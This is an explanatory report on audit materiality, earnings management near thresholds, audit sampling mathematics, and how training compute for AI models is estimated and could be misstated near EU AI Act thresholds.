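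An SEC advisory committee heard the complaint about cost in 2008. About 1,000 of some 12,000 listed companies had restated their accounts the year before. Critics told the committee that investors could no longer distinguish serious restatements from trivial ones, and that the delays caused by restating could put companies in default, because loan agreements often require accounts by a certain date. One proposal was to confine SAB 99 to the question of whether a small error can be material, and even supporters of the proposal agreed that it can.

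Companies can correct a small error without a formal restatement if they consider it immaterial to past accounts. They may correct the old figures in their next report or put the whole correction through the current year. Acito and colleagues found 2,748 such corrections between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked for a justification in only 116 cases, or 4.2%. Those justifications were typically equivalent to five to ten manuscript pages, so writing one was a real but limited burden.

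The researchers could read the correspondence in 108 of these cases. In all of them, the company had called its error immaterial, but about 40% admitted that at least one of the nine circumstances in SAB 99 counted against that conclusion.

| Circumstance | Cases in which the company admitted it, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely | 38 |
| The error raised managers' pay | 8 |
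| The error affected an important part of the business | 8 |
| The error turned a loss into a profit or the reverse | 3 |
| The error hid a failure to meet forecasts | 2 |
| The error affected regulatory compliance | 1 |
| The error concealed an unlawful transaction | 1 |
| The error hid a change in a trend | 0 |
| The error affected compliance with a loan or other contract | 0 |

Few of these companies admitted that their error crossed a threshold, and none admitted that it hid a covenant breach. Companies may take such errors seriously, since one that restated its accounts because of a breach would not be in the sample. Some may also have chosen not to disclose them. Of the 41 companies that discussed only some of the nine circumstances, 21 left out whether the error had turned a loss into a profit or the reverse, and 11 left out loans and other contracts. Another 11 companies discussed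 none of the nine.

The SEC challenged only 17 of the 108 justifications and openly disagreed with the company's conclusion in seven. In one of the seven, it objected that the error changed whether cash flow from operations was positive or negative, but it eventually accepted the company's view. Acito and colleagues suggest that the SEC may have been lax, found the arguments convincing, or wanted to reserve restatements for clearly material errors. Companies that admitted one of the circumstances in SAB 99 were more likely to be challenged, which gives companies some reason not to admit it. However, there were too few challenges to support a firm conclusion.

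Companies also used circumstances to argue that a large error was immaterial, although SAB 99 discusses only how circumstances can make a small error material. In roughly a third of the cases, the company argued that the percentage looked large because profit or another benchmark was unusually low. In speeches, SEC staff have accepted a break-even year as a possible excuse. This seems to conflict with the warning about losses turned into profits, but that warning applies only when the error is large enough to cross zero. If a company earned $2 million and reports $3 million, the error is 50% of true profit, but the company made money either way. If it lost $400,000 and reports a profit of $600,000, the same $1 million error turns a loss into a profit.

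A company's excuse that a figure was abnormally low still needs checking. Of 69 quarterly or annual figures that companies described this way, 15 were at or above the company's own average for the previous three years. The SEC did not challenge any of these claims.

### Do companies shade their figures near a line?

If companies misreport to get past a threshold, there should be too few results just short of it and too many just beyond it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for this pattern in company profits. They grouped companies into narrow bands of profit and compared the number in each band with the number expected from a smooth distribution. For example, if the expected number of companies with a very small loss is 100, based on the neighbouring bands, and only 60 report one, some of the missing 40 probably reported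 a profit instead.

Researchers found that companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in profit from the previous year and unusually many small increases. Reporting a profit rather than a loss matters because it may get a company better terms from suppliers and lenders, and a higher share price.

The pattern does not show which companies changed their figures, or that any of them lied. A company can avoid a small loss by booking a sale too early, but also by postponing maintenance or making a few more sales before the year ends. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, tried to separate accounting choices from the other explanations. They estimated how much of each company's profit came from discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend on managers' judgement, such as an estimate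 of how many customers will not pay.

If managers were using discretionary accruals to avoid small losses, companies with small profits should have had more of them than companies with small losses. Both groups had unusually high levels, and similar proportions used them to raise profit. The gap in the distribution also remained when the researchers looked only at companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their profit. The researchers could not confirm that discretionary accruals were the main cause of the gap, but accepted that their method might be too weak to detect the manipulation.

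Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton made a more basic objection in papers from 2005 and 2009, arguing that researchers had created the pattern by how they scaled the data and chose their samples. To compare large companies with small ones, researchers usually divide profit by market value, but investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. Suppose one company earns 10 cents a share and its shares cost $10, while another loses 10 cents a share and its shares cost $4. After scaling, the profit is 1% of the share price and the loss is 2.5%. The loss is now farther from zero than the profit, which can leave a gap just below zero even if nobody has changed a figure. When Durtschi and Easton changed the scaling or the sample, the gap disappeared.

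Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that these changes had hidden a real gap. If profits are unscaled and the bands are the same width for every company, a band that suits a company worth $2 billion is far too wide for one worth $10 million. It mixes companies that could easily have avoided a loss with others that had no chance of doing so. Burgstahler and Chuk divided American companies from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by market value, left the profits unscaled, and used wider bands for larger companies. The gap was statistically significant in the three groups of larger companies, but the evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

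Burgstahler was defending his own earlier finding, so independent evidence is useful. Degiannakis et al. used a test that does not depend on the width of the bands and found a break at zero in both scaled and unscaled profits. They found no break after removing the part of profit that managers could influence. Burgstahler and Chuk cite Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company reporting. The scaling and selection effects had not changed, so they can't easily explain why the gap disappeared.

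The gap at zero was therefore probably real, though some of it may have come from honest effort or from how researchers handled the data. It also seems to have depended on what companies gained by getting above zero. Dechow and colleagues found that the gaps at zero and at the previous year's profit shrank over time, while the gap at analysts' forecasts grew.

Covenants provide a more direct test because researchers can measure how far each company is from its own covenant limit. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, used a large database of private loan agreements and found clear evidence that managers act to avoid breaking covenants. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, so many borrowers have little room for error. The scaling objection is weaker here because researchers can compare a company's covenant ratio with the required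 ratio without using share prices.

Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and got similar results. They then varied the width of the bands, how they calculated each company's distance from its covenant, and the statistical test. The conclusion generally held, although it was sensitive to the width of the bands. As with profits, a company may have met its covenant by misreporting or by actually improving its finances, for example by selling assets or delaying spending.

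### AI models near the thresholds

Published estimates do not yet show whether AI models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning based their forecasts on models from 2017 to 2023, and EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI Act only in December 2023. Few of those training runs could have been a response to either threshold. The researchers suggest that such rules could make it less attractive for companies to release models above the thresholds in the future, but they did not find such a pattern.

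Newer data would still include few models near the threshold. If about 15 models a year fall in the factor-of-ten band around 10^25, a smooth distribution would put about 1.5 a year between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 and the same number between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25, or about nine in total over three years. If half of the developers above the threshold moved below it, about seven models would be below and two above. A fair coin tossed nine times gives at least seven heads about 9% of the time, so even avoidance on this scale could easily be mistaken for chance.

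The available databases could also miss a cluster. The list that Kumar and Manning used is more likely to omit models that are further behind the frontier, so similar lists will probably omit more of the models around 10^25 as the frontier advances. A developer that keeps its model small to avoid the rules may also attract less attention, so the lists may omit its model.

Another difference is that the accounting studies used figures that companies reported themselves. Notifications to the European Commission will mostly cover one side of the 10^25 threshold. Outside estimates cover both sides, but they aim to measure the true amount of compute, so they can show that a developer has miscounted only if its own figure is available for comparison. Suppose one developer stops training at 9.5 × 10^24 to stay below the threshold, and another trains to 1.05 × 10^25 and does not notify the Commission.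 Only the first has acted lawfully, but an outside estimate that could be wrong by more than 10% cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

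## How does a sample put a limit on error that nobody has looked at?

After setting a tolerable misstatement for an account, an auditor has to judge whether the actual error is larger, usually by examining only a small part of the account. Many audits once covered every transaction, but early in the twentieth century American companies grew too large for that. Auditors began to test selected items instead, with no agreed way of deciding how many. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, describes a 1955 publication in which several accountants each planned the samples for the same audit, and their plans showed no clear pattern.

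Testing a few items counts as sampling only if the auditor uses them to draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a company buys $2 million of equipment in a year, with five purchases making up $1.6 million and 400 small ones the other $400,000. An auditor who checks the five large purchases has tested 80% of the money but has learned nothing about the 400 small ones. The auditor can leave those untested if other evidence suggests they are sound, or sample them.

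### How much assurance the sample must supply

Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. The audit risk model is a formula for combining it with other evidence:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an account would contain a material misstatement if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it.

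The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of listed American companies, splits detection risk into two parts: the risk that the detailed test of individual items misses a misstatement, and the risk that all the auditor's other tests miss it. Those other tests include analytical procedures, which check whether a figure is plausible given related data, such as whether the wage bill fits the number of employees. The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates the other risks, and divides the first by the product of the rest to find the acceptable risk for the detailed test.

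An auditor might accept an audit risk of 5%, set inherent risk at its maximum of 1, and expect the company's controls to miss half of such misstatements and the analytical procedures to miss 30% of the rest. The detailed test may then carry a risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. If the auditor doesn't rely on controls or other tests, the detailed test may carry a risk of only 5%. The last column of the table uses a formula derived below to estimate how many items the auditor would have to select if the tolerable misstatement is 5% of the account.

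| Control risk | Risk that other tests miss the misstatement | Risk the sample may carry | Selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 14 |

Favourable judgments about the controls and the other tests can therefore cut the sample by almost two-thirds or more. The PCAOB warns that the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula. Each percentage should describe what happens once the earlier checks have failed. An auditor may assume that analytical procedures miss 30% of misstatements because they miss that share of ordinary mistakes. They could miss more when a manager overrides a control, because the manager can also invent an explanation for the odd figure that results. If the analytical procedures always fail when the controls do, a sample with a 33% risk leaves an audit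 risk of 17% instead of 5%.

A 5% risk means that if an account is misstated by the tolerable amount, the auditor has a 5% chance of accepting it. The chance that an accepted account is misstated is different, because it also depends on how many of the accounts tested are misstated. Suppose auditors test 1,000 accounts and accept all the sound ones. If 100 accounts are misstated by the tolerable amount, the auditors accept five of them along with 900 sound ones, so about 0.6% of the accepted accounts are misstated. If 900 are misstated, they accept 45 of them along with 100 sound ones, so about 31% of the accepted accounts are misstated.

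### Errors that come from sampling and errors that do not

Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor who tests a sample reaches a different conclusion than they would have by testing every item. In a test of recorded amounts, the sample can lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that an account is free of material misstatement (incorrect acceptance) or that it is materially misstated (incorrect rejection).

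When an auditor wrongly rejects an account, the mistake is normally discovered because the auditor does more work or the company objects and produces more evidence. The audit costs more but still reaches the right answer. After an incorrect acceptance, nothing prompts anyone to look again. Auditors therefore set the risk of incorrect acceptance first, often at 5% when the sample is their main evidence. They control the risk of incorrect rejection mainly by taking a somewhat larger sample.

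Non-sampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling risk. The international standard on sampling, ISA 530, makes the same distinction. An auditor may choose a test that cannot find the error, or may see an error and fail to recognise it. Writing to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company left out. A larger sample doesn't reduce this risk, since an auditor who cannot recognise a forged invoice will miss it even when checking every invoice.

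The PCAOB's version of the risk model assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible because audit firms have quality controls. That assumption is weak when somebody has designed the records to deceive the auditor, and the 5% in the calculation does not include the risk of such deception.

The only amendment to AS 2315 that takes effect on 15 December 2026 changes the paragraph on non-sampling risk and leaves the rules on choosing and evaluating samples as they are. The current paragraph states that firms can make this risk negligible through planning, supervision and the proper conduct of their "audit practice", and refers to AS 1110. The PCAOB (2024) is withdrawing AS 1110, so the amendment deletes the reference and shortens "audit practice" to "audit". The PCAOB later postponed the change by a year, and Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026) confirms that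 the December 2026 date still holds.

### Where the factor of three comes from

Monetary unit sampling treats an account as a line of individual dollars and gives each recorded dollar the same chance of selection. Suppose a company's books list $10 million owed by customers, and its auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $500,000. If entirely fictitious invoices overstate the account by exactly that amount, 5% of the recorded dollars are false.

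If the overstatement is $500,000, a dollar picked at random has a 95% chance of belonging to a genuine invoice, so the chance that n random dollars all do is 0.95^n. This is 5.1% for 58 dollars and 4.8% for 59. If the auditor picks 59 dollars and finds nothing wrong, either the overstatement is below $500,000 or the auditor got a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

Auditors usually reach almost the same number with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing a certain number of rare events when one knows how many to expect on average. If the sample should contain R false dollars on average, the chance that it contains none is e^−R. Setting this chance to 5% gives R = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, which auditors round to 3.0. The average number of false dollars is also the sample size multiplied by the share of dollars that are false, and in the case the auditor wants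 to rule out, that share is the tolerable misstatement divided by the book value. Therefore:

n = R × book value / tolerable misstatement

In the example, n = 3.0 × $10,000,000 / $500,000 = 60. The Poisson formula gives one more selection than the exact calculation because it slightly overstates the chance of finding no errors.

The AICPA gives factors of 1, 2 and 3 for risks of about 37%, 14% and 5%. In the example, these correspond to 20, 40 and 60 selections. Each extra 20 selections cut the remaining risk by a little under two-thirds but never eliminate it, so certainty would need a complete check.

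Entirely fictitious invoices are the hardest overstatements to find, because they concentrate the error in the fewest dollars. If the wrong invoices are overstated by only 20% of their recorded value, it takes $2.5 million of them to produce a $500,000 overstatement. That is a quarter of the account, so the chance that 60 selections miss every wrong invoice is about three in 100 million. A sample designed to catch fictitious invoices will therefore also catch smaller percentage errors that add up to the same amount, provided that no invoice can be wrong by more than its recorded value.

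To choose the sample, the auditor divides the $10 million by 60 to get an interval of $166,667. The auditor then picks a random starting point within the first interval, perhaps the 40,000th dollar, and keeps a running total of the invoices, which in 1983 could be done on an adding machine. The auditor selects the invoice containing the 40,000th dollar, then the one containing the 206,667th, and so on through the account. The AICPA compares each selected dollar to a hook that pulls out the whole invoice.

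Any invoice of at least $166,667 is certain to be selected. An invoice for half that amount has a 50% chance, and one for $1,000 has a 0.6% chance. The auditor thus concentrates on large invoices, which can contain the largest overstatements, without sorting the invoices by size first. A very large invoice may be selected more than once, so the auditor may examine fewer than 60 invoices.

### Why the number of invoices hardly matters

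The formula doesn't include the total number of invoices. If an error affects 5% of them, the chance that 60 random selections all miss it is 4.6%, whether there are 10,000 invoices or ten million. The chance that each selection finds an error depends on how common errors are, so the sample doesn't have to be a fixed percentage of the whole.

The size of the population matters much only when it is very small. If there are just 100 items and five are wrong, an auditor who selects 60 will miss all five less than 1% of the time, because each sound item removed makes the wrong ones more common among the rest. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing all five, selecting 45 items is enough.

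The tolerable misstatement matters far more. Because it is the denominator of the formula, halving it doubles the sample.

| Tolerable misstatement as a share of book value | Selections at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 2.5% | 120 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

Under the rule described earlier, an error is material if it carries a figure past a threshold, so the closer the reported figure is to the threshold, the larger the sample an auditor needs. If a company must hold $200 million of current assets and reports $201 million, an overstatement of more than $1 million would mean it falls short. An auditor who relied on sampling alone to rule out an error that large would have to select 603 items. If the company reported $200.1 million, the auditor would have to select 6,003.

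### What happens after the auditor finds an error

Suppose that 59 of the 60 selections are correct, but one invoice recorded at $10,000 should have been $8,000. The known error is $2,000, or 20% of the recorded amount. Each selection represents an interval of $166,667, so the auditor assumes that the whole interval is overstated by 20%, which gives a projected error of $33,333.

The auditor also needs an upper limit, since the sample may have contained proportionally fewer errors than the whole account. With no errors in the sample, the limit was 3.00 intervals, or $500,000. With one wholly false item, the limit is about 4.74 intervals, because a sample expected to contain 4.74 false dollars on average would have a 5% chance of containing one or none. The first error therefore adds 1.74 intervals, which the AICPA rounds up to 1.75.

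Since the invoice is only 20% wrong, it adds 20% of the 1.74 that a completely wrong invoice would add. The upper limit is (3.00 + 0.20 × 1.74) × $166,667, or about $558,000. That is more than $500,000, so an auditor who wanted no more than a 5% risk of missing a $500,000 overstatement can't accept the account on this evidence.

The projected error is still only a fifteenth of the tolerable amount. Most of the $558,000 comes from the size of the sample, and the account may well be fine. The auditor has several ways to proceed.

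One option is to select more items. Some auditors double the sample by halving the interval to $83,333 and keeping the same starting point, so the new sample contains the old one. If the additional 60 items are correct, the upper limit falls to about $279,000 and the auditor can accept the account.

This second chance makes the test slightly easier to pass than the stated 5% suggests. If $500,000 of the invoices are fictitious, the first sample contains none of them 5.0% of the time. It contains exactly one in another 14.9% of cases. In one in twenty of those cases, the extra sample contains none, which would bring the limit to $396,000. The total risk of incorrect acceptance is therefore 5.7%. The increase is small for one extension but would grow if the auditor kept extending the sample until the result was acceptable.

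The auditor can also carry out different tests of the same account. If these justify a 10% risk for the sample instead of 5%, the factors fall from 3.00 and 1.75 to 2.31 and 1.58, and the upper limit becomes about $438,000. The limit changes because the auditor needs less assurance from the sample, which is still the same. But an auditor who wants to finish may look for a reason to accept a higher risk after seeing the result.

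The auditor can also ask the company to find the cause. If an old price list produced the error, the company can correct every invoice that used the list. A total correction of $60,000 would bring the upper limit just below $500,000. If someone inflated the invoice on purpose, doubt about the company's other records matters more than the calculation.

Auditors can avoid much of this by planning for some error. In the AICPA's simplest method, an auditor who expects $50,000 of error multiplies it by 1.6, subtracts the resulting $80,000 from the tolerable $500,000, and divides the remaining $420,000 by three. The interval becomes $140,000 and the sample grows from 60 to 72, which reduces the risk of incorrectly rejecting the account. One invoice overstated by 20% would then give an upper limit of $469,000, so the auditor could accept the account without further work.

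Sometimes the auditor cannot complete a test because the company has lost the supporting documents. Under the PCAOB's approach, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong. If one of the 60 invoices has no documents and the rest are correct, treating it as wholly false gives an upper limit of about $792,000. The auditor must then look for other evidence about that invoice and also consider whether the missing documents suggest fraud. In tests of a company's controls, auditors ordinarily count an item they cannot check as a failure.

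Monetary unit sampling suits accounts in which errors are rare and mostly overstatements. For accounts with many errors in both directions, the AICPA recommends classical variables sampling. An auditor might check 200 of 1,000 inventory items, find that they are overstated by $60 each on average, and estimate an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole inventory. The auditor can use the spread of the individual errors to judge how uncertain this estimate is.

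When a sample contains no errors, there is no spread, so the formula wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero, as if the auditor had proved the inventory exact. For this reason, the AICPA cites a suggested minimum of 20 to 50 errors. Precision also takes more sampling under this method. To halve the margin of uncertainty, the auditor needs about four times as many items.

### What sampling the records will miss

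The arithmetic so far concerns overstatement. If a company records a debt to a supplier as $1,000 when it owes $500,000, an interval of $166,667 gives that entry a 0.6% chance of selection. If the company instead recorded a $1,000 debt as $500,000, the auditor would be certain to select it. If the company leaves the debt out, there are no recorded dollars to select, so the chance is zero.

The upper limit also fails for understatements, because it holds only if no item is wrong by more than its recorded value. The $1,000 entry is wrong by 499 times that amount. An auditor who selects 60 entries and finds them all correct can say that the account is probably not overstated by more than 5%, but has no comparable limit on how far it is understated. The AICPA's guide restricts its calculation to overstatements and advises auditors to consider a separate test if understatement is a significant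 concern.

The PCAOB tells auditors who are looking for items missing from a company's records to sample from a source that would include those items. To look for unrecorded debts at 31 December, an auditor can sample the payments the company made in January and February. If a payment on 20 January was for goods that arrived on 12 December, the company owed the money at the end of the year and should have recorded the debt. For unrecorded sales, the auditor can start with shipping documents and check that each shipment has a recorded sale.

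When the auditor samples from payments instead of recorded debts, a debt missing from the books can show up as a recorded payment. If the company paid out $20 million in the two months and the auditor can tolerate $500,000 of unrecorded debts, the formula gives 120 selections. If all 120 payments relate either to new purchases or to debts already in the books, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than $500,000 of the payments settled unrecorded debts. Sampling from payments also makes a large omission more likely to be selected than a small one.

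This conclusion applies only to the payments on the list. The list would not include debts that the company still hadn't paid at the end of February, or debts that it paid from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor can compare the list with statements obtained directly from the banks, but somebody still has to identify all the banks. To find omissions, an auditor needs a second source that is complete and that the person responsible for the omissions could not easily alter.

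When a developer claims training compute just below a threshold, the main concern is understatement, so sampling the entries in the developer's own total would test for the wrong error.

### How large firms sample

For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked sampling experts at the head offices of six international audit firms, including the Big Four, about their firms' sampling policies. Four of the firms emphasised statistical methods for testing recorded amounts, and monetary unit sampling was the most common. The other two relied more on methods that use the auditor's judgment at some stage, such as choosing the items. Under auditing standards, these methods should still produce samples similar in size to statistical ones.

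The highest confidence level each firm required was about 95%, but the lowest ranged from 30% to 63%. With a tolerable misstatement of 5%, a confidence level of 30% requires about seven selections, compared with 60 at 95%. Most samples contained between 10 and 100 items. The firm with the 30% minimum used it when it considered both inherent and control risk low and its analytical procedures effective, which is how the risk model is supposed to work. A reader who knows only that an auditor "tested a sample" therefore knows very little about how much misstatement the auditor could have detected with it.

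Tests of controls produced a similar range. Given the inputs the firms reported, an auditor who expected no failures would examine between 22 and 59 items. The smaller sample gives 90% confidence that a control fails less than 10% of the time, and the larger one gives 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. A control failure does not always mean an error in the accounts, since a payment that lacks a required signature may still be correct.

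One firm requires at least 25 selections when it tests the revenue of a listed company, in addition to any analytical procedures. The company in the earlier example had $1.5 billion of revenue and performance materiality of $3.75 million, or 0.25% of revenue. If $3.75 million of that revenue were fictitious, 25 randomly chosen dollars would miss all of it 94% of the time. To reach 95% confidence from sampling alone, the auditor would need 1,200 selections. Twenty-five is only a minimum, and auditors also examine the largest items separately. But with a sample that small, nearly all the assurance has to come from the company's controls and the auditor's other tests.

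All six firms also allow some haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a random method while trying not to favour any of them. Auditing standards permit this, but Christensen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hall and others as some evidence that auditors struggle to choose unbiased samples this way. They add that a spreadsheet can easily select a random sample.

Three of the firms require larger samples when auditors select items haphazardly for tests of recorded amounts, and three do not. A larger sample only partly offsets selection bias. If false invoices are half as likely to be picked as genuine ones, perhaps because their file is awkward to reach, the risk of incorrect acceptance with 60 selections is about 21% instead of 5%. Increasing the sample by half, the most that a later edition of the AICPA guide suggests, reduces the risk to about 10%. Selecting items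 randomly would remove the bias with almost no extra work.

Auditors also have trouble with the errors they find. All the firms generally require them to project an error in the sample to the whole account, but some let them exclude an error they consider an anomaly. One firm forbids this. At another, auditors exclude errors this way in fewer than half of the tests that use sampling, and need not consult anyone outside the team. One expert said "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection". Another said teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small, as the $2,000 error in the example would.

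Two of the firms often plan for no misstatement, which keeps the sample small. But if the auditor then finds an error, they must do more work unless they can explain it away as an anomaly. Anyone designing such a test for a regulator should settle in advance who decides what counts as an anomaly, and by what criteria.

The survey covered policies as head offices described them in 2015, so actual practice may be worse or better. Christensen and colleagues note that PCAOB inspection reports had already identified difficulties in 2008 with how sample errors were treated. Drawing on work by Durney, Elder and Glover, they suggest more training and standard templates for the calculation.

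Inspectors can check practice more directly because they read the auditors' files. Criticism in PCAOB inspection reports has led several firms to rely more on sampling to test revenue. But the board may read fewer files in future. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspections to concentrate less on individual files and more on each firm's system of quality control, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. An inspector who reviews only the system can see that a firm requires auditors to project errors, but needs the files to find out whether they did.

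## How is training compute measured, and how far off can the figure be?

Developers calculate training compute from a few quantities that they know or can estimate, because nobody records 10^25 operations one by one. An auditor therefore has no list of operations to sample the way they would sample invoices. The European Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and the annex to its guidelines describes two, one based on the chips and the other on the model.

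### Two formulas for the same run

The hardware-based formula multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

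The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design calls for. Most language models are transformers, and in a "dense" transformer every parameter helps to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. For large dense transformers, the count comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

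Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The run uses 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 25 days (2.16 million seconds), and each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If utilisation is 50%, the first formula gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two methods agree to within about 1%.

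Now suppose the developer never measured utilisation and assumes 40%. The hardware-based figure falls to 8.5 × 10^24, which is a fifth too low and puts the model below the 10^25 threshold when it should be above it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Here that would be 9.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold even though one of the two estimates was right. An annex to the study uses the harmonic mean, which gives 9.5 × 10^24. Averaging reduces an error in one estimate but doesn't remove it. Close to a threshold, it would be more cautious to use the higher figure until the developer has explained the gap.

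### Which input is most likely to be wrong

In the hardware-based method, a developer can read the number of chips and the hours from its logs and the peak speed from a data sheet, but utilisation is harder to determine. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. The total is proportional to utilisation, so a developer that assumes 40% will get a total that is 20% too low if the true value is 50%, and a third too high if it is 30%.

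The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. In one, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second. The training compute is therefore about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower threshold in the guidelines. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold.

The peak speed can also introduce error, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If a developer measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak but then multiplies it by the 8-bit peak, its compute figure will be twice what it should be.

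They also describe a long run that sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers only. The chips did about as much work per second as before, but utilisation rose because it was now measured against a lower peak. A checker therefore can't use a utilisation figure without knowing which peak the developer used.

The two methods may not be independent. Training software usually calculates utilisation by counting the operations that the model's design requires, then dividing by the time taken, the number of chips and the peak speed of each chip. If a developer puts this utilisation into the hardware-based formula, the time, chips and peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based count again. If the software missed 20% of the operations, both figures would be 20% too low and would still agree. Comparing them is a useful check only if utilisation is measured another way,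 such as with the activity counters built into the chips.

A developer using the architecture-based method knows the number of parameters exactly. It can also count the tokens, as long as it counts a text again each time the model trains on it. The larger danger is applying the formula to a model or training method it doesn't fit.

### Where 6PD goes wrong

A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts, so most of its parameters are not used for that token. For example, the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. If we assume its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters and 3.1 × 10^24 with the active ones. The first figure is about seven times the EU threshold and the second is less than a third of it.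 Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both use active parameters. The guidelines offer 6PD only for dense models and tell developers of other models to count the operations in each pass through the model.

Developers can get this count wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts model that compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The training software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which overstated the total about threefold. It reported a utilisation of 54%, which would have made the job one of the most efficient in the company's fleet, but the corrected figure was 18%. In a second case, the software counted every layer of a mixed design as a standard layer and reported 25% utilisation, while the chips' counters showed 16%.

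Long texts cause the opposite error. A transformer compares each token with the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, but 6PD omits these comparisons. In a standard design of width d, where d numbers represent each token, a layer has about 12d² parameters and needs 24d² operations to process a token. In a text of n tokens, the comparisons add about 2dn operations per token on average, which increases the total by a fraction of about n/(12d) over the 6PD figure. At a width of 10,240, the increase is 7% for texts of 8,192 tokens and 107% for texts of 131,072 tokens.

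Developers usually train on very long texts only briefly, so the effect on total compute is smaller. Such texts were used in about 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count, so the formula's figure was about 6% too low.

The guidelines try to limit 6PD to models that are large compared with the length of their texts, but the test in the footnote seems to use the number of parameters by mistake. According to the arithmetic, the model's width is what should be well above a twelfth of the text length. A model with 120 billion parameters would fail the test as written only if its texts ran to around a trillion tokens, so the test excludes no models in practice.

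The formula 6PD can miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model generates ten answers for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six that the formula counts, so 6PD counts 23% of the total.

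AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations searching for each move and only about 10^11 training on it, according to Erben and colleagues. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, language models are not close to that ratio. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the training after the first main phase made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, but most developers do not publish the split.

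### Accurate counts of the wrong operations

These are all counting errors. A developer can also make a definitional error, where it measures operations perfectly but reports the wrong total because it left out a category that the law includes. A company makes a similar error when it adds up its accounts correctly but forgets a subsidiary. Better instruments don't fix this, and the two formulas will still agree if the developer applies both to the same incomplete list of activities.

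The guidelines define training compute in two ways, so the same model can have two correct totals. For ordinary general-purpose models, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25, developers must use the cumulative amount, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative amount includes the compute for generating synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model produces, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. When a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, it must also count the training that produced those weights (the values of the parameters). Developers may leave out:

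- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them;
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another;
- training reward models and value functions, which score the model's work during reinforcement learning;
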